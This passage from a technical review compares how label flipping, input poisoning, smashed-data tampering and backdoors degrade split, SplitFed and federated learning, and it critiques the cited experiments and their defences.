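A poisoned input takes the same two routes, but it changes the smashed data and the other factors in both formulas, so extreme input values can produce very large gradients. A wrong label changes only the error signal, which has a limited size in an ordinary classifier.

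In version 1 of SplitFed, the main server keeps a separate copy of its layers for each client. Each client's layers and the matching server copy are trained together just as a full model is in FL. The main server then averages its copies, and a second server averages the clients' layers. If both servers average at the same times and with the same weights, the result is exactly FedAvg, so label flipping should do the same damage as in FL, wherever the cut layer is. *Convergence Analysis of Split Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Data* (2024) also allows the two servers to average after different numbers of steps, in which case the result would no longer exactly match FedAvg.

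Version 2 has only one copy of the server's layers, so a bad update takes effect there without first being averaged with good ones. *Data Poisoning Attack by Label Flipping on SplitFed Learning* (Gajbhiye, Singh and Gupta, 2023) found that version 1 was more robust than version 2 to targeted label flipping in most cases. This fits the recency effect that Tirana and colleagues measured in version 2 without any attack.

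### Why robust averaging of the client layers is not enough

Even if the fed server identifies a malicious client perfectly and leaves its layers out of the average, the main server has already trained on that client's smashed data and labels. In the next round, every honest client receives gradients from the damaged server layers. These gradients shift the honest clients' updates in a similar way, so the updates don't stand out under a rule that looks for outliers.

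A toy model with two parameters shows how this can play out. The client's weight $c$ and the server's weight $s$ multiply an input of 1, so the output is $sc$. Nine clients label this input 1, which is correct, and a malicious one labels it −1. If both servers average over all ten clients and training minimises the squared error, the output settles at the average label, 0.8. If the fed server excludes the malicious client and the main server doesn't, the weights change at the rates

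$$\dot c = (1 - sc)\,s, \qquad \dot s = (0.8 - sc)\,c$$

The client weight $c$ pulls the output towards 1, and the server weight $s$ pulls it towards 0.8. When the weights are equal, the pulls balance at an output of 0.9. But $c$ is still growing and $s$ is still shrinking at that point, and a larger $c$ strengthens the server's pull, so the output drifts down to 0.8. Excluding the malicious client from only one average, whether at the fed server or the main server, therefore only delays the damage.

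The main server could apply its own robust rule. In version 1, it has a separate copy of its layers for each client and can compare them. In version 2, like an SL server, it has no parallel copies to compare.

*MISA* (Wan, Ning and colleagues, 2023) measured the two routes separately on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. The malicious clients tampered with the smashed data to damage the server's layers, altered their own client layers, or did both. This is model poisoning, which is stronger than data poisoning, but no other experiment separates the routes so clearly. Both servers used the same robust rule. The last three columns give the accuracy drop in percentage points.

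| Rule on both servers | Accuracy without attack | Smashed data only | Client layers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 52.13% | 5.90 | 4.82 | 15.19 |
| Trimmed mean | 73.78% | 4.57 | 29.96 | 32.97 |
| Median | 72.79% | 5.56 | 22.66 | 37.86 |

Under the median, the combined attack lowered accuracy by about 10 points more than the two separate attacks added together. Wan and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the two halves of the model. The effect did not appear under the trimmed mean, where the combined drop was slightly smaller than the sum of the separate drops.

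Testing only attacks on the client layers therefore understates the risk. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2022) tested only these attacks in *Security Analysis of SplitFed Learning*, which reported that SplitFed lost five times less accuracy than FL.

In the same CIFAR-10 set-up, ordinary label flipping lowered accuracy by about 7 points under all three rules. Wan and colleagues found that this loss stayed fairly stable as the malicious share rose from 5% to 25%. They give no result for plain averaging, so it isn't clear how much the robust rules helped.

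### Label flipping on digits and heartbeats

Zahir-Ismail and Shukla ran the closest experiment to a direct test of poisoned labels in SplitFed. They trained a network of ten dense layers on MNIST with ten clients, each training on 5,000 images. They also trained a network of four convolutional and two dense layers on heartbeat signals with five clients. They used half of the 26,490 heartbeat samples for training, or about 2,650 per client.

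Either none, 20% or 40% of the clients were malicious, and they flipped labels in one of three ways:

- **Untargeted.** The client gives all its examples the same label.
- **Targeted.** The client relabels one class, which the model recognises well, as another class that it also recognises well.
- **Distance-based.** The client relabels one class as the class of the input that differs most from it, measured by the straight-line distance between the raw values.

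The researchers also moved the cut layer, so that clients held two or four of the ten layers in the digit model and two or three of the six in the heartbeat model. The table gives the percentage accuracy in each setting.

| Task and client layers | No attack | Untargeted, 20% | Untargeted, 40% | Targeted, 20% | Targeted, 40% | Distance-based, 20% | Distance-based, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
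| Digits, 2 of 10 | 96.46 | 95.92 | 89.86 | 96.13 | 91.35 | 96.09 | 90.77 |
| Digits, 4 of 10 | 96.54 | 95.54 | 86.06 | 94.89 | 90.58 | 95.37 | 88.56 |
| Heartbeats, 2 of 6 | 88.87 | 86.99 | 33.87 | 88.23 | 83.19 | 87.99 | 76.67 |
| Heartbeats, 3 of 6 | 88.89 | 75.00 | 26.50 | 87.42 | 82.62 | 79.77 | 75.46 |

On heartbeat data with the deeper cut, accuracy fell by 13.9 points when one of five clients was malicious and by 62.4 points when two were. On digit data, the same shares of malicious clients lowered accuracy by at most 1.7 and 10.5 points, respectively.

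The study reports relative drops in accuracy, and five of the 24 don't match the accuracies listed beside them. For example, it gives a drop of 11.48% for the distance-based attack on heartbeats with 40% malicious clients and the shallower cut, but the accuracies imply 13.7%. The same 11.48% appears for the untargeted attack on digits with 40% malicious clients and the deeper cut, where the accuracies imply 10.9%, so it may be a copying error.

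Two statements in the study's text are wrong or unsupported. It says the results show a loss of accuracy even with 10% malicious clients, but the experiments tested only 0%, 20% and 40%. The heartbeat experiments could not have tested 10%, because they had only five clients. The text also attributes the 86.06% accuracy on digits to 20% malicious clients, while the table lists it under 40%.

Distance-based flipping did more harm than targeted flipping in seven of the eight comparisons, although both relabelled a single class. Zahir-Ismail and Shukla attribute the difference to distance-based flipping's choice of a very different target class. But they also chose which class to relabel partly by how well the attack worked, so the two attacks may not have relabelled the same class.

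The untargeted attack did more damage on both tasks when the cut was deeper. Zahir-Ismail and Shukla argue that a client with more layers has more opportunity to attack. That would make sense if the client altered its layers directly, but a client that flips labels trains its layers honestly. In version 1 with matched averaging, moving the cut should change nothing. The difference could come from how the two servers combined their updates. It could also be due to chance, since the study reports one accuracy for each setting and no measure of the variation between runs.

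### Why accuracy collapsed when most labels were correct

When two of the five clients in the heartbeat experiment were malicious, the model's accuracy fell to 33.87% or 26.50%, even though about three-fifths of the labels for each kind of heartbeat were still correct. By the majority argument, an ideal model would have kept its accuracy.

Ambiguous heartbeats may account for some of the loss. Suppose a model trained on clean data gives a heartbeat's right class a probability of $p$ and the attackers' class a probability of $t$. If the attackers relabel 40% of all examples as their class, the answer changes when

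$$0.6\,p < 0.4 + 0.6\,t, \quad\text{i.e.}\quad p - t < \tfrac{2}{3}$$

A model that divides its probability between only these two classes would switch its answer for any heartbeat on which it was less than 83% confident. These switches can't easily explain a loss of 55 to 62 points, because the clean model classified nearly 90% of heartbeats correctly and was probably confident about most of them.

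Averaging may have made the drop in accuracy worse. A client with only one label has no data that contradicts the wrong answer, so it can push the model towards that answer very quickly. In the one-parameter example used earlier for FedAvg, honest clients end a round at $z=4$ and the model answers correctly when the average is positive. If two of five clients are malicious, the average turns negative when both end up beyond $z=-6$, which is 1.5 times as far from zero as the honest clients. A single malicious client would have to end up beyond $z=-16$, four times as far from zero as the honest clients. This would explain why accuracy fell so much more with two malicious clients than with one.

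The order of training could also matter if the main server kept a single copy of its layers and trained on one client's data at a time, because the final accuracy would then depend on which client came last. A malicious client would come last in 40% of runs, so the chance of one coming last at both cut positions is only 16%.

None of these explanations accounts for the much smaller drop in accuracy on digits, where malicious clients also gave 40% of the training data a single label. Digits are easier to classify, and the digit model was trained on nearly four times as many examples. Either difference could matter, but the study did not vary them separately.

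The results for individual heartbeat classes make the collapse harder to interpret. Zahir-Ismail and Shukla say that the malicious clients relabelled everything as the class with the highest test accuracy, which should have made the model predict that class too often. In the 2023 preprint, however, they report that recall for the best-recognised class fell from 0.99 to 0.10, and that predictions were concentrated in the class with the lowest recall in the clean model.

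The preprint's figures for training without poisoning also can't all be right. In four of the five heartbeat classes, recall is higher than precision, so the model predicted the class more often than it occurred. In the fifth, the two are almost equal. Since the model makes one prediction per heartbeat, the fifth class would have to make up more than 70% of the test data. The model recognised only 78% of that class, so its overall accuracy could have been at most about 83%, not the reported 88.87%.

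The digit results have a similar problem. For each digit, the preprint reports the same recall at both cut positions under the untargeted attack, and these recalls average about 83%. MNIST's test classes are nearly equal in size, so accuracy should be close to that average, but the reported accuracies are 89.86% and 86.06%. The collapse on heartbeats may well be real, but the experiment needs to be repeated before anyone draws a general threshold from it.

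### Poisoned inputs do far more harm than poisoned labels

Gajbhiye and colleagues concluded that 10% malicious participants can drastically reduce accuracy, and that untargeted flipping reduces it more than targeted flipping. Zahir-Ismail and Shukla's results on digits only partly agree, since accuracy fell by less than 2 points even with 20% malicious clients.

Two recent defence papers compare poisoned labels with poisoned inputs at the same malicious share. *HealSplit* used ten clients with IID MNIST data, and Xie, Huang and Lyu (2026), in *TOFD*, used 100 clients with IID or non-IID MNIST data. In both, 20% of the clients were malicious and the model was ResNet-18, a much larger network than MNIST needs. Malicious clients either altered their images and kept the labels, or shifted the labels and kept the images. These are the accuracies in percent:

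| Method | *HealSplit*, inputs | *HealSplit*, labels | *TOFD*, IID, inputs | *TOFD*, IID, labels | *TOFD*, non-IID, inputs | *TOFD*, non-IID, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 10.12 | 79.23 | 10.73 | 60.02 | 10.29 | 48.53 |
| Trimmed mean | 11.12 | 79.71 | 10.28 | 55.43 | 10.03 | 49.90 |
| Median | 46.42 | 80.44 | 88.85 | 83.00 | 85.14 | 87.78 |
| Krum | 76.77 | 82.95 | 91.96 | 89.80 | 87.15 | 86.44 |
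| HealSplit | 96.86 | 96.72 | 91.28 | 67.17 | 88.15 | 54.56 |
| TOFD | — | — | 92.92 | 92.69 | 90.08 | 89.95 |

Under plain averaging, poisoned inputs reduced accuracy to about 10%, the same as guessing among ten digits. Without an attack, the same model scored 96.90% in the *HealSplit* experiment. In the *TOFD* experiment, it scored 95.58% on IID data and 93.63% on non-IID data.

Dilution can't stop this attack because its strength depends on the size of the gradients as well as the number of bad examples. Both papers define input poisoning as adding a change to the image, and neither limits the size of the change. If the altered images contain extreme values, the malicious clients may send updates as extreme as a model poisoner's. This would also explain why the median and Krum recover so much accuracy in the *TOFD* experiment. These results are weak evidence about an attacker whose altered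 images must still look like ordinary digits.

The trimmed mean did no better than plain averaging against poisoned inputs. In the *HealSplit* experiment, the trimming parameter was 10. With ten clients, this presumably means 10%, or one client removed from each end. Two clients were malicious, so one of them could remain in the average.

The three studies report very different accuracy losses from label poisoning on IID digits. With 20% of clients malicious and plain averaging, the loss was at most 1 point in Zahir-Ismail and Shukla's untargeted attack, 17.7 points in *HealSplit* and 35.6 points in *TOFD*. If the malicious clients changed all their labels, about four-fifths of the pooled labels for each digit were still correct in every study.

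Memorised labels may explain part of the gap. If 20% of the labels are wrong, a model that copied the label of the most similar training image would get about 80% of its answers right, which is close to the *HealSplit* figure of 79.23%. ResNet-18 is large enough to memorise labels, and training lasted 100 epochs in one experiment and 300 in the other, compared with 40 for the digits in the 2023 preprint. But this kind of memorisation can't explain the figure of 60.02%, and nobody has tested network size and training time separately in SplitFed.

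*Evaluating Security and Robustness for Split Federated Learning Against Poisoning Attacks* (2024) found that most of the attacks it tested on four data sets disrupted models that had already converged, or kept accuracy down after the attack ended. Its examples are altered client parameters, alone or with tampered smashed data, and flipped labels combined with tampered smashed data. They don't include plain label flipping, so the result doesn't contradict the quick recovery that Tolpegin and colleagues saw in FL.

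### Filtering smashed data before the server trains on it

The main server can try to block the second route by checking the smashed data before it updates its layers. Zahir-Ismail and Shukla suggest looking for clients whose smashed data differs from the others', though they did not test this. Such a check could easily miss label flipping, because all clients start a round with the same layers and an image at first produces the same smashed data whether or not its label is correct. To catch label flipping, the server has to compare the smashed data with the label.

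HealSplit links each piece of smashed data to its nearest neighbours and looks for tight clusters with few links to the rest. It removes the suspicious pieces and replaces them with artificial ones, which another network checks against their labels. The links depend only on distances between smashed data and ignore the labels, so this first step should be poor at finding flipped labels. In its own paper, HealSplit nevertheless kept 96.72% accuracy under label poisoning. In the *TOFD* experiment it reached only 67.17% on IID data, barely above plain averaging, which is more in line with its design. (Xie and Lyu developed both defences, so the poor result is unlikely to come from unfamiliarity with the method.)

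In TOFD, the server compares the distribution of each client's smashed data for each label with a running average over data it accepted earlier. An image of a 3 labelled "5" stands out because it is far from the actual fives. If a client's data looks unusual, the server tests how far adding it would shift the distribution of the trusted clients. If the shift is no larger than the one caused by removing some trusted client, the server treats it as normal variation, which protects honest clients with non-IID data.

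The server then removes only the suspicious examples and keeps the rest of the client's data. When Xie and colleagues discarded whole clients instead, accuracy on non-IID MNIST fell from 81.79% to 71.53%. Even if the main server rejects a malicious client's smashed data, the client's layers can still enter the fed server's average. TOFD tries to reduce the remaining damage by training a separate network on the rejected examples and pushing the server's layers away from that network's predictions. Without this step, accuracy was 79.98%, only about 2 points lower.

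Xie and colleagues also varied the share of malicious clients from 5% to 25% on non-IID MNIST with 100 clients. These clients poisoned their inputs and tampered with their smashed data. The table gives accuracy in percent. Its first column of figures is the accuracy at a 20% malicious share plus the reported drop in accuracy at that share.

| Method | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
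| Median | 91.52 | 87.85 | 82.37 | 77.24 | 72.94 | 71.19 |
| Krum | 88.21 | 85.09 | 82.54 | 77.81 | 72.90 | 70.02 |
| HealSplit | 93.28 | 89.79 | 86.08 | 81.00 | 75.11 | 73.79 |
| TOFD | 92.48 | 91.04 | 88.50 | 85.38 | 81.79 | 79.09 |

Accuracy fell even at low shares of malicious clients. Up to 20%, the median lost almost one point of accuracy for each additional percentage point of malicious clients, and TOFD lost about half a point. The comparison omits plain averaging, which scored only 10.66% against the same attack at 20%.

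Most of the loss under the median and Krum probably came from the tampered smashed data, not the poisoned inputs. At a 20% share on the same data, poisoned inputs alone lowered accuracy by 6.4 points under the median and 1.1 under Krum. Tampered smashed data alone lowered it by 27.3 and 23.6 points, more than the two attacks did when used together. It isn't clear why adding poisoned inputs weakened the attack. The sweep doesn't show how accuracy falls under data poisoning alone.

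The median also did worse than plain averaging against tampered smashed data, losing 17.2 points on IID data compared with 3.7 for the plain mean. A rule that works well against extreme updates can therefore give little protection against tampered smashed data, and may even increase the damage.

TOFD needs the labels to sort the smashed data by class. In the U-shaped form of SplitFed, which Thapa and colleagues also describe, the server never receives the labels, so it can't detect that an image of a 3 is labeled "5".

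## Direct comparisons of federated and split training

To find out whether splitting a model makes it easier to poison, researchers have to train both designs on the same data and attack them in the same way. The accuracy losses measured in SplitFed aren't enough, because FL might have lost just as much on the same task. Only a few of the available experiments compare the designs directly. Most of these test model poisoning instead of data poisoning, and most compare FL with SplitFed instead of plain SL.

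As the previous section explained, splitting the model doesn't change the effect of label flipping in version 1 of SplitFed with matched averaging. Any difference in that effect must come from another feature of the design, such as the single copy of the server's layers in version 2. Splitting does affect model poisoning, because a malicious client can directly overwrite only the layers it holds.

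### Where the fivefold advantage comes from

Khan and colleagues compared FL with version 2 of SplitFed, using 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. The malicious clients knew the honest clients' updates and the aggregation rule, which was either the trimmed mean or the median. They sent updates as far from the average honest update as the rule would let through.

The researchers trained two image networks, AlexNet and VGG11, on IID CIFAR-10 data. They also trained a small network on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters and digits in which each client holds one person's writing. They ran SplitFed with the cut layer in three different positions. The table gives the accuracy drop in percentage points.

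| Network and rule | FL | SplitFed, shallow cut | SplitFed, middle cut | SplitFed, deep cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, trimmed mean | 49.3 | 9.05 | 29.39 | 41.42 |
| AlexNet, median | 29.19 | 7.42 | 26.34 | 29.1 |
| VGG11, trimmed mean | 47 | 14.68 | 40.93 | 46 |
| VGG11, median | 39.5 | 6.81 | 36.92 | 39.5 |
| FEMNIST network, trimmed mean | 18 | 0 | 2.3 | 8 |
| FEMNIST network, median | 8 | 0 | 1.6 | 5.2 |

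The abstract's claim that SplitFed lost a fifth as much accuracy as FL holds on CIFAR-10 only at the shallow cut. With AlexNet and the trimmed mean, FL lost 5.4 times as much accuracy as SplitFed at the shallow cut, 1.7 times as much at the middle cut and 1.2 times as much at the deep cut. On average across the four CIFAR-10 rows, FL lost 41 points, while SplitFed lost 9 at the shallow cut, 33 at the middle cut and 39 at the deep cut.

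VGG11 with the deep cut did worse than FL under attack. Its accuracy fell to 21% with the trimmed mean and 26% with the median, while FL's fell to 26% and 32%. The drops were almost the same, but the split model started from a lower accuracy.

SplitFed kept more of its advantage on FEMNIST, where FL lost 2.3 times as much accuracy as SplitFed with the deep cut under the trimmed mean and 1.5 times as much under the median. But these runs used a weaker attack, because accuracy on FEMNIST fell below 10% with the CIFAR-10 settings. Khan and colleagues therefore reduced the learning rate to a tenth and began poisoning after several clean rounds.

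The conclusion that the attacks are stronger on IID data is doubtful because the IID and non-IID experiments also used different images, networks, learning rates and attack starting times. Any of these could explain the difference.

Khan and colleagues also varied the share of malicious clients on CIFAR-10. Accuracy began to fall when 2% were malicious and fell sharply at 10%. At 30%, AlexNet with the middle cut scored about 10%, the same as random guessing among ten classes. With the trimmed mean, raising the malicious share from 10% to 15% increased the accuracy drop by 11 points in FL and by 4 points in SplitFed.

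They report that FL also lost more accuracy than SplitFed with each of the other five-point increases in the share of malicious clients up to 30%. This can't be true of the middle cut if the collapse at 30% happened under the trimmed mean. At 20% malicious clients, FL with AlexNet had fallen to 13% accuracy, about 3 points above guessing, while SplitFed was at 34%. SplitFed must then have lost about 24 points between 20% and 30%, far more than FL could still lose. A gap between the two designs at 10% or 20% malicious clients may therefore mean only that SplitFed collapses at a somewhat higher share.

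The tables contain no results for plain averaging, so the experiment can't show how splitting affects an undefended model. They also give only one number per setting, with no measure of the variation between runs.

### Does it help that clients control fewer parameters?

Khan and colleagues attribute the advantage to the number of parameters that a malicious client can change. A rule like the median limits how far an attacker can move any one parameter, but an attacker can still move many of them slightly. If it moves each of $d$ parameters by $\delta$, the whole model moves a distance of

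$$\delta\sqrt{d}$$

With millions of parameters, this distance can be large even if no single value looks unusual. A SplitFed client sends only its own layers to the fed server, so $d$ is smaller.

The CIFAR-10 results fit this explanation only loosely. A standard VGG11 with one fully connected layer has about 9.2 million parameters, and the client's share of them at each cut depends on the layer sizes. The table compares that share with SplitFed's accuracy drop relative to FL's.

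| Cut | Share of parameters on the client | Drop relative to FL, trimmed mean | Drop relative to FL, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 1% | 31% | 17% |
| Middle | 10% | 87% | 93% |
| Deep | 49% | 98% | 100% |

At the middle cut, malicious clients could change only a tenth of the parameters, yet they did about nine-tenths as much damage as in FL. By the distance formula, they could move the model only about a third as far. A likely reason for the extra damage is that every input passes through the client's layers first, and honest server layers can't recover information lost there. With the shallow cut, clients hold only two of the eight convolutional layers, and the server may be able to adapt to changes in their output.

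The explanation also has little bearing on data poisoning. A shallow cut leaves fewer parameters that a model poisoner can change directly, but it doesn't limit a data poisoner in the same way, because a wrong label affects both halves of the network wherever the cut is.

### The server's layers as a second target

The malicious clients in Khan and colleagues' experiment altered only their own layers, so at the shallow cut they left about 99% of the VGG11 network untouched. Khan and colleagues named tampering with the smashed data as a possible further attack but left it for later work.

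Wan and colleagues argued that the claim of robustness depended on this omission. They used the set-up from the previous section to compare their attack on both halves of the model, MISA, with four other attacks. The table gives the accuracy drops in percentage points.

| Attack | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client layers only, tailored to the rule | 42.13 | 27.77 | 30.78 |
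| MISA | 15.19 | 32.97 | 37.86 |
| Updates that oppose the honest direction | 4.98 | 16.27 | 12.26 |
| Random noise | 5.31 | 1.27 | 1.24 |
| Label flipping | 6.87 | 7.06 | 7.03 |

The tailored attack is the one Khan and colleagues used. MISA did more damage than this attack by 5 points under the trimmed mean and 7 points under the median, although its malicious clients didn't know which rule the servers used. Under Krum, the tailored attack reduced accuracy to 10%, the level of guessing. Since Krum selects a single update, an attacker who knows how to get selected can replace the average completely.

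These results show that SplitFed can lose a lot of accuracy, but not that it loses more than FL, because Wan and colleagues didn't run the same attacks on FL. The FL losses of 47 and 39.5 points that Khan and colleagues measured with VGG11 are larger than any that MISA caused, but the networks differ, and Wan and colleagues used non-IID data.

Label flipping is the only data poisoning in the table. The accuracy loss from it stayed surprisingly stable between 5% and 25% malicious clients, even though five times as many malicious clients should supply about five times as many wrong labels. The robust rules may have counteracted most of the additional flips, or something other than the wrong labels may have caused part of the loss. A run with plain averaging would help distinguish between these explanations.

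Moving the cut deeper made every attack more effective, including label flipping. The label-flipping result agrees with what Zahir-Ismail and Shukla found for untargeted flips. The number of parameters that the client controls can't fully explain why label flipping became more effective.

Wan and colleagues also varied how evenly the classes were spread over the clients. All the attacks weakened as the data became more even, although MISA still lowered accuracy by about 20 points on nearly IID data. Khan and colleagues concluded the opposite, but Wan and colleagues' result is better evidence because they kept the data set and the network the same.

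*Evaluating Security and Robustness for Split Federated Learning Against Poisoning Attacks* found that SplitFed's robustness also depends on the number of clients, the size of the bottleneck and the type of split. Any ratio between FL and SplitFed, such as the fivefold one, therefore applies only to the configuration that produced it. Defences intended for FL reduced the risk but did not remove it.

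### Poisoned data in federated and split learning

In *USPLIT-VQA*, Syfullah and Khalil (2026) came closer to comparing FL with plain SL under data poisoning. They trained a model to answer questions about medical images, with 4,923 training questions and 218 possible answers. Five clients held IID data. The split design was U-shaped, and the clients trained the server's layers one after another in each round.

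Malicious clients flipped 30% of their labels and added a backdoor trigger to 20% of their examples. If the clients held equal amounts of data, each malicious client flipped 6% of the pooled labels, and the triggers raised the pooled poisoned share to at most 10%. These are the accuracies and backdoor success rates, in percent, without a defence:

| Malicious clients | FL, accuracy | Split, accuracy | FL, backdoor success | Split, backdoor success |
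|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 64.2 | 62.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 of 5 | 62.7 | 61.2 | 3.9 | 44.1 |
| 2 of 5 | 61.3 | 60.6 | 93.0 | 95.3 |
| 3 of 5 | 58.0 | 59.2 | 97.0 | 96.3 |

With one, two and three malicious clients, FL lost 1.5, 2.9 and 6.2 points of accuracy, while the split model lost 1.3, 1.9 and 3.3. The split model became more accurate than FL when there were three malicious clients, but these differences are too small to firmly conclude that it is more robust.

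The test set has 1,055 questions, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points from chance alone. Results also varied between experiments. In their main comparison, Syfullah and Khalil report 65.88% for FL on the same data without an attack. This is 1.7 points higher than in the table above, and the difference is larger than the accuracy FL lost to one malicious client.

The amount of training also differed between the two designs. FL clients went through their data three times per round, while the published algorithm for the split design has each client go through it once. More local training lets each client's model fit its own data more closely before the server averages the models, which could increase or reduce the effect of poisoned examples.

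The two designs differed much more clearly in the backdoor results. With one malicious client, the backdoor succeeded 44.1% of the time in the split model but only 3.9% in FL, possibly because averaging in FL shrinks one client's changes to about a fifth. With two malicious clients, it succeeded more than 90% of the time in both designs. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which design is safer, since with one malicious client the split model lost slightly less accuracy than FL but was far more vulnerable to the backdoor.

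The split model's result for one malicious client might also depend on when in the round that client trained, because of the recency effect in sequential training.

### When only one design has a defence

Syfullah and Khalil also developed a defence for the split design. The server compares the gradients that each client produces in its layers and gives each client a reputation based on how well those gradients agree with the others'. A client with a low reputation has less influence on training. With one malicious client, the defence reduced that client's weight by 98.2%, kept accuracy at 65.2% and held backdoor success at 0.6%.

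Crediting splitting for the difference between this 65.2% and FL's 62.7% would be misleading, because FL had no defence. Even with no malicious clients, the defended model scored 65.7%, 3.2 points higher than the undefended split model.

Measured from that higher starting point, the defended model lost more accuracy than the undefended one, dropping 3.1 points compared with 1.9 with two malicious clients, and 4.8 compared with 3.3 with three. It was still more accurate in both cases, but the backdoor succeeded 83.5% and 94.2% of the time.

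Park and colleagues compared plain SL with SplitFed under label flipping and two kinds of tampering at the point where the model is split. They gave SplitFed a version of their group-based defence but left plain SL undefended. On MNIST, SplitFed trained stably under label flipping, unlike plain SL. Averaging the client layers and discarding the worst groups could each have steadied the model, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

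Park and colleagues also used a learning rate ten times higher for SplitFed so that it would learn about as fast as plain SL, but SplitFed still learned very slowly on CIFAR-10 under all three attacks. Slow training and poisoning both lower accuracy after a fixed number of rounds, so it can be hard to tell how much each contributed to the accuracy measured at that point.

They left FL out because the attack models were incompatible. That is reasonable for tampering at the cut, since an FL client doesn't exchange smashed data or its gradients with a server. But label flipping works the same way in FL, so including FL for that attack would have allowed a direct comparison of all three designs.

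### Damage that stays with one client

*Reliable Short-Term Load Forecasting using Robust Federated Split Learning Framework* (Manzoor, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares FL with a split-federated design for predicting electricity demand. It reports the average forecasting error, in megawatts, under an attack on one client's model.

In federated learning, the error rose to 12 MW and the percentage error stayed at 100% for all clients. In the split design, clients not under attack had errors below 5 MW and percentage errors below 40% after ten rounds. Manzoor and colleagues conclude that splitting the model limited the damage to the affected client.

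Whether the attack would stay contained in other split designs depends on which layers the clients share. In Thapa and colleagues' SplitFed, the fed server averages the clients' layers, so one client's altered layers would affect every client. The attack was model poisoning, so the result doesn't show whether the effects of poisoned training data would also stay contained.

An average over all clients could hide this kind of difference. If one of ten clients has a useless model and the others are unaffected, average accuracy falls by only a tenth as much as that client's accuracy.

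### Comparisons without a separate poisoning test

*Privacy-preserving multimodal federated learning pipeline for cyber-resilient healthcare systems* (Tanvir, Rabby and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that detects cyberattacks from network traffic and patient records. The system combines federated training, an optional split model for medical records and robust aggregation. When 30% of clients were malicious, its accuracy fell 7.4 points, from 95.3% to 87.9%. The strongest of the other models in the poisoning test, a neural network that combines both kinds of data, lost 11.4 points.

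The poisoning test can't show whether splitting helped, because it didn't include FL and SL as separate designs. Tanvir and colleagues measured a plain federated model's accuracy without an attack (92.3%) but left that model out of the poisoning test. Their accuracies for the full system on the combined data also differ, from 95.3% in the main results to 98.7% in a later test of its privacy protections. This 3.4-point gap is nearly half as large as the accuracy drop under poisoning.

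Jeong, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Distributed Learning Frameworks in AI-Driven Network Intrusion Detection*, compared FL, SL and SplitFed on the same network and data. They assumed that all eight clients were honest and did not study poisoning, but their results show how much the designs can differ even without an attack.

On IID data, FL, SL and SplitFed all exceeded 97% accuracy. When the clients held different amounts of data and different mixes of classes, SL fell to 91.45%, while FL and SplitFed stayed above 97%. When each client held only one class, SplitFed reached 95.88%, FL 84.33% and SL 45.52%.

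SL's poor performance on non-IID data may not mean that it is more vulnerable to poisoning, even though a client with flipped labels also pulls the model towards an unusual view of the data. Jeong and colleagues attribute the poor performance partly to the fact that clients in this study didn't synchronise their first layers, as they would in ordinary SL. FL clients also went through their data ten times per round, while SL clients did so once.

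The ranking of the designs also varies between studies. SplitFed scored more than 11 points higher than FL on one-class clients here, but 11 points lower in the experiment by Tirana and colleagues, where each client held mostly one class.

Such differences make it hard to compare accuracy drops on non-IID data. An attack that left the one-class SL model at 40% would lower its accuracy by only 5.5 points, while one that left SplitFed at 80% would lower its accuracy by almost 16. SplitFed would appear far less robust by this measure, even though its accuracy would still be twice as high.

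## When a few malicious clients matter and when they do not

In most of the experiments described so far, 10% to 50% of clients were malicious. Ten percent is one hospital in a group of ten, but 100 million phones in a keyboard app with a billion users. Researchers disagree about how relevant results at these shares are to large deployed systems. The answer depends partly on the attacker's goal, because planting a backdoor usually takes much less poisoned data than causing a large drop in overall accuracy.

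### How many phones an attacker could control

Shejwalkar and colleagues make the best-known case against worrying about large shares of malicious clients. They distinguish two kinds of FL. In cross-device FL, thousands to billions of phones or similar devices take part, and the server picks a small fraction of them in each round. In cross-silo FL, up to a hundred organisations, such as banks or hospitals, all take part in every round.

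Earlier studies of untargeted attacks commonly assumed that up to 25% of clients were malicious, and earlier studies of defences assumed up to 50%. For Gboard, Google's keyboard app, 25% would be about 250 million phones. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and disable their protections, but 250 million would cost more than $6 billion. Renting a network of hijacked devices or compromising a popular app would also be expensive. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that anyone with that much access could make money more directly through bank fraud or ransomware. An insider at the app's developer might control 10% or more of the clients, but could probably control the server too.

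By one estimate, an attacker could realistically poison the data of up to 0.1% of clients. For model poisoning, which requires breaking into each device, the estimated limit is 0.01%. These figures come from surveys and discussions among federated learning experts, not from records of real attacks, so they could easily be off by a factor of ten. Even such small percentages can mean many devices, since 0.1% of a billion phones is a million.

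### Accuracy at realistic shares

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested these shares on three data sets with non-IID clients. The third, Purchase, consists of shopping records in 100 classes. The table gives accuracy under plain averaging.

| Data | Clients | Clients per round | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 50 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
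| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 25 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 25 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Data poisoning lowered accuracy by at most 2 points, even though the malicious clients held a large share of the data. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the single malicious client had 50,000 mislabelled images, as many images as all the honest clients combined, so it held half of the data. By the same calculation, malicious clients held about half of the data in the FEMNIST experiment and a third in the Purchase experiment.

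The pooled poisoned share is therefore a poor predictor here, partly because the server rarely picked a malicious client. At a 0.1% share, about 5% of rounds on FEMNIST and 2.5% on the other two data sets included one, and honest clients could repair the model between those rounds.

The researchers reported the highest accuracy that the model reached in any round. This is reasonable if the operator tests every version and deploys the best one, but otherwise the loss could be larger. This matters most for model poisoning, where a single malicious update could ruin the model. With 50 clients per round and 0.01% of all clients malicious, about 92% of 500-round runs would include at least one such update. The 73.4% accuracy on FEMNIST may therefore be that of a model saved before the attack, not of the model at the end of training.

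The FEMNIST figures are also uncertain because the paper reports two different sets of losses. The introduction gives the losses in the table, 2 points for data poisoning and 10 for model poisoning, but the results section gives about 5 and 2 points, respectively.

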